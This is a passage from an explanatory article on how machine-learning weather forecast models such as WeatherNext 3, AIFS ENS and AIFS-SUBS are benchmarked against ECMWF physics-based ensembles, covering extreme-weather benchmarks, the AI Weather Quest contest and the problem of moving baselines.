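Google scored each model against the analysis that model started from. Both analyses come from the same ECMWF fields but are converted to the 0.25° grid in different ways, which *WeatherNext 3* acknowledges changes the scores noticeably. For surface variables, Google used truth data on a 0.1° grid, which favours its own finer model. After allowing for these differences, Google still found WeatherNext 3 ahead on most surface variables and lead times.

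The live test also shows that the best baseline is not always obvious. AIFS ENS v2 did well at rain gauges against both WeatherNext 2 and ENS, the two baselines in the 2024 rain test. WeatherNext 3 might therefore have had a smaller lead in the 2024 test if it had been compared with AIFS ENS.

Two forecasts a day for six weeks give 84 forecasts, but these are far from independent, because each covers 15 days and fewer than three 15-day periods fit into six weeks without overlapping. A 10% average lead across many upper-air targets is still unlikely to be luck, though a 1% or 2% difference on one variable could be. The test period also includes no northern winter.

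As the developer, Google also decided what to leave out of the evaluation. WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict direct sunlight under clear skies, but those forecasts were much worse than expected. Google excluded them from both the release and the evaluation. The cyclone test includes a storm only if both WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3 forecast it, so storms that either model missed are not counted. Google discloses these choices and had a reason for each, but an outside benchmark would be more convincing because Google would not choose its cases or variables.

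### Benchmarks for damaging weather

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for five kinds of dangerous weather between 2020 and 2024. It uses observations as truth where possible, and its scores correspond to practical questions, such as how early a model forecast a heatwave or how far a cyclone's predicted landfall was from the actual one. The baseline is HRES. The table summarises the results for AIFS Single, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an earlier version of FourCastNet, though not every model appears in every comparison.

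| Event | Truth | Learned models compared with HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves | Weather stations | Results vary by region |
| Severe freezes | Weather stations | Trouble forecasting the lowest temperatures at longer lead times |
| Days with severe thunderstorms | Storm reports from North America and Australia | Better at placing the area at risk, usually slightly worse at giving an early signal |
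| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | ERA5 | Better overall shape almost everywhere, better landfall position only in North America |
| Tropical cyclones at landfall | IBTrACS | Pressure mostly better in the Western Hemisphere, wind worse in the Eastern |

One of the scores for thunderstorms is the critical success index, which divides the area where the forecast and the event overlap by the area that either of them covers. If each covers 100,000 km² and half of each overlaps the other, the index is 50,000 / 150,000, or 0.33. A forecast therefore gets some credit if its area is roughly right.

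The benchmark can separate parts of an event that an average would combine. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, AIFS Single was the only learned model to forecast the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, but no learned model beat HRES on the overnight low. The overnight low matters because heatwaves are deadlier when people cannot cool down at night.

McGovern and colleagues added "marginal" days, when heat, cold or thunderstorms were nearly extreme, to avoid rewarding exaggerated forecasts. All the learned models beat HRES on the marginal temperature days, but they generally predicted too much risk on the marginal thunderstorm days. There are no marginal cases yet for cyclones or atmospheric rivers.

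These results show the risk of judging a model by global averages, but they do not show that physics-based forecasts are better at extremes in general. The benchmark so far covers only single forecasts, though ensemble scores are planned, and most of the learned models in it are several years old. McGovern and colleagues took many cases from disaster lists, news reports and Wikipedia, which probably favours well-reported regions. Some newer models were trained on weather from the test years.

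A fixed rule makes the choice of cases easier to defend. *ExtremePhysBench*, for example, counts a heatwave when heat stress exceeds the local 95th percentile for at least three days over at least 1,600 grid cells. It used rules like this to select 820 events from 2022 to 2025, regardless of how any model had forecast them. It also tests physical structure, which *Extreme Weather Bench* does not.

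Google has replaced the evaluation code of WeatherBench 2 with a new version, WeatherBench-X. According to the project page of Rasp and colleagues, users should switch to the new code, but the existing guide to the data still applies. Changing the software does not by itself change the baseline, because a researcher can run the new code on the same 2020 forecasts from HRES and ENS and face the same problem as before.

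### A live contest three and four weeks ahead

In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, developers can't tune a model to the test because they submit their forecasts before the weather happens. Since August 2025, teams have submitted weekly forecasts for days 19–25 and 26–32. They predict sea-level pressure worldwide, and temperature and precipitation over land. According to ECMWF, more than 45 teams took part in the first year.

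At this range, a forecast cannot say much about the weather on a particular day. The teams instead give the chance that the weekly average will fall into each fifth (quintile) of the values usual for that place and time of year. The score is the ranked probability skill score, or RPSS:

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²,

RPSS = 1 − RPS / RPS of the climatology.

F_k is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in the lowest k fifths, and O_k is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The climatology gives each fifth a 20% chance.

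Suppose a team gives the fifths, from coldest to warmest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The RPSS is 0.36 if the week turns out to be in the warmest fifth and −0.47 if it is in the coldest. When the probabilities are exactly right, many such forecasts together score only about 0.08, so low scores are normal at this range, even for a perfectly calibrated forecast that clearly favours warm weather.

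The contest compares entries with climatology, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for this range, and an average of six physics-based systems from different centres. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 all six systems scored below climatology for precipitation, even after bias correction, although their average scored above it. A model could therefore have beaten ECMWF on precipitation and still scored below climatology.

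Guan and colleagues belong to MicroEnsemble, a Microsoft-led team whose MicroDuet model came first for every variable and lead time in that period. The team also won the period from December to February. According to ECMWF, a Chinese team called LP was second for week three and third for week four, while ECMWF's own AIFS team was third for week three and fourth for week four. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* list CMAandFDU (from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers for March to May.

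MicroDuet improves on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by correcting its output in two ways. One correction uses past errors at each place and time of year, and the other mixes in recent observations and climatology. MicroDuet applies both to the ECMWF forecast and to a version already corrected by a neural network, then combines the results. When Guan and colleagues applied their method to ECMWF forecasts from 2016 to 2024, the RPSS for temperature rose by 26–37% compared with ECMWF's usual bias correction. ECMWF's output can therefore yield a better forecast than its standard product, so the standard product is a somewhat easy baseline.

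Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's physics-based forecast over the first two periods. Only MicroDuet was significantly better for every variable and lead time. The best purely learned model had a clear advantage mainly for precipitation. They conclude that purely learned systems need more work to reliably beat physics-based ones on temperature and pressure at these lead times.

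The number of models with positive skill has grown since the competition began. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of this growth to new entrants. Among models that had competed in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

Each period lasts only 13 weeks. If the difference between two models' scores varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05, its 13-week average has a standard error of about 0.014, which could easily hide a true lead of 0.01. Each team can also enter three models, and the contest had received forecasts under 74 model names by March 2026, so some will do well by luck. MicroDuet won two successive periods, so luck is unlikely to explain its success, but the order of the teams just below it is much less certain.

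For the contest's second year, ECMWF is adding regional scores, tropical storms and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards around the globe. It also plans to add an average of the machine-learning models as a reference alongside the physics-based ones. The average would be harder to beat than a single model.

### AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF has adapted AIFS ENS into AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It uses 24-hour steps, so a six-week forecast needs 42 steps instead of 168, and errors have fewer chances to build up. Its grid is coarser, at about 1°, but it includes more of the stratosphere, where disturbances can influence surface weather for weeks.

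Events of this kind are rare, so a single test year contains too few of them. *Extending Data-Driven Forecasting to Sub-Seasonal Timescales* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore left 2007–2011 out of training and compared AIFS-SUBS with the IFS on those five years. It scored each forecast as a departure from the usual climate of the model that produced it.

With most of the bias removed, the two systems were in most cases about equal from week three onwards. AIFS-SUBS was better in the tropics in the first two weeks but worse there for some temperatures in weeks five and six. Its clearest gain was for the Madden–Julian Oscillation. Forecasts of the tropical cloud and rain linked to it remained useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. Five years contain few independent cases of the oscillation, and Schloer and colleagues want more live tests before treating this gain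 as established. The model was also trained on data from both before and after the test years, which could have helped it slightly.

A version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 took part in the AI Weather Quest. Over 29 weeks, its average score was slightly higher than that of the IFS. The IFS was better for temperature, while the learned model was significantly better for precipitation in week three. The learned ensemble had 200 members and the IFS had 51. An ensemble of N members drawn at random from the climatology has an expected RPSS of −1/N, which is −0.005 for 200 members and −0.020 for 51. Ensemble size alone could therefore explain a difference of about 0.015 when skill is low, so the narrow overall lead is not good evidence that the learned model is better. Users do benefit from the larger ensemble, which is practical to run because an AIFS-SUBS member uses about 200 times less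 energy than an IFS member.

### Forecasts from observations alone

AI-DOP, ECMWF's experimental system for forecasting directly from observations, changes the comparison in a different way. It replaces the analysis as well as the forecast step, and learns

p(y_{k+1} | y_{k−m}, …, y_k),

the distribution of the next set of observations given the latest ones. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows* (2026) describes how such systems use "warm-up" cycles to build up a full picture of the atmosphere before the forecast begins. In the version that ECMWF began bringing into real-time use in November 2026, the model reads the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. It trains on observations too, so it uses neither ERA5 nor the IFS analysis.

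Preparing the observations takes little time. ECMWF can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest data arriving, and sees no basic obstacle to updates every half hour. Real-time use brings problems that may not show up in tests on past data, such as late reports, faulty instruments and satellites that stop working.

Beating ENS would still be a major result for models that learn only from observations. In May 2026, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* described a significant gap between these models and operational physics-based systems. ENS benefits from ECMWF's full data assimilation, while AI-DOP uses only some of the available observations. Comparing them tests the whole process from observation to forecast.

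Comparing AI-DOP with ENS alone would not show which part of the forecasting chain is weaker. Adding AIFS ENS would help, because it is a learned model that starts from ECMWF's analyses. If AI-DOP lost to AIFS ENS by about as much as it lost to ENS, the starting state would be a likely cause. Scoring the forecasts against observations would also be fairer than scoring them against the IFS analysis, because ENS and AIFS ENS both start from that analysis.

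### The cost of a moving baseline

Using the latest learned model as the baseline makes a win harder to achieve, but it makes results from different years harder to connect. WeatherNext 3 has a CRPS about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2. To estimate its lead over ENS, a reader could multiply this by the lead of FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. With the 10.8% from the 2023 test, the result is

1 − 0.95 × 0.892 = 15%.

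Using the lead of about 14% from the 2022 test gives 18%. Neither answer is reliable, because the two tests used different years, ground-truth data and targets. Each further model in the chain would add uncertainty. Google avoids the problem for many variables by also publishing direct comparisons with ENS in an appendix.

Outside researchers also have less control over a company's model. For the 2024 tests, Google used a version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to the end of 2023. The public forecasts come from a later version, and *WeatherNext 3* gives the end of that version's training data as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another. A university group testing its own model on 2024 could not safely use the later version as a baseline, because that version had already trained on that year. Outside researchers can rarely retrain such a model themselves, since training WeatherNext 3 took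 nearly 14 years of processor time, spread over many chips.

The physics-based ENS avoids this problem because ECMWF does not fit the forecast model to the archive the way developers fit a neural network. Its forecasts are available for many past years. Each new cycle changes the benchmark, but ECMWF documents these changes, so researchers can tell which version produced a given forecast. They can also score a new model and ENS on the same dates.

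There are good reasons to stop using ENS as the main baseline for medium-range upper-air forecasts. A full ENS archive is large, and even Google used 48 members in its 2024 tests because it did not have them all. Beating ENS also no longer distinguishes strong learned models from one another.

They are weaker reasons for leaving ECMWF forecasts out altogether. The WeatherNext 3 cyclone test compares only two closely related Google models. If both make the same mistake because they were trained on the same data, the comparison won't reveal it. Adding ENS would have shown whether WeatherNext 3's improved wind-speed forecasts are also better than those of a model that computes cyclones from physical equations. For temperature at stations, a post-processed ENS would be a fairer comparison than the raw one. A clear win over ECMWF's physics-based ensembles would still be informative at three or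 four weeks ahead, or for models that start from observations alone, because the ensembles are still hard to beat in those cases.
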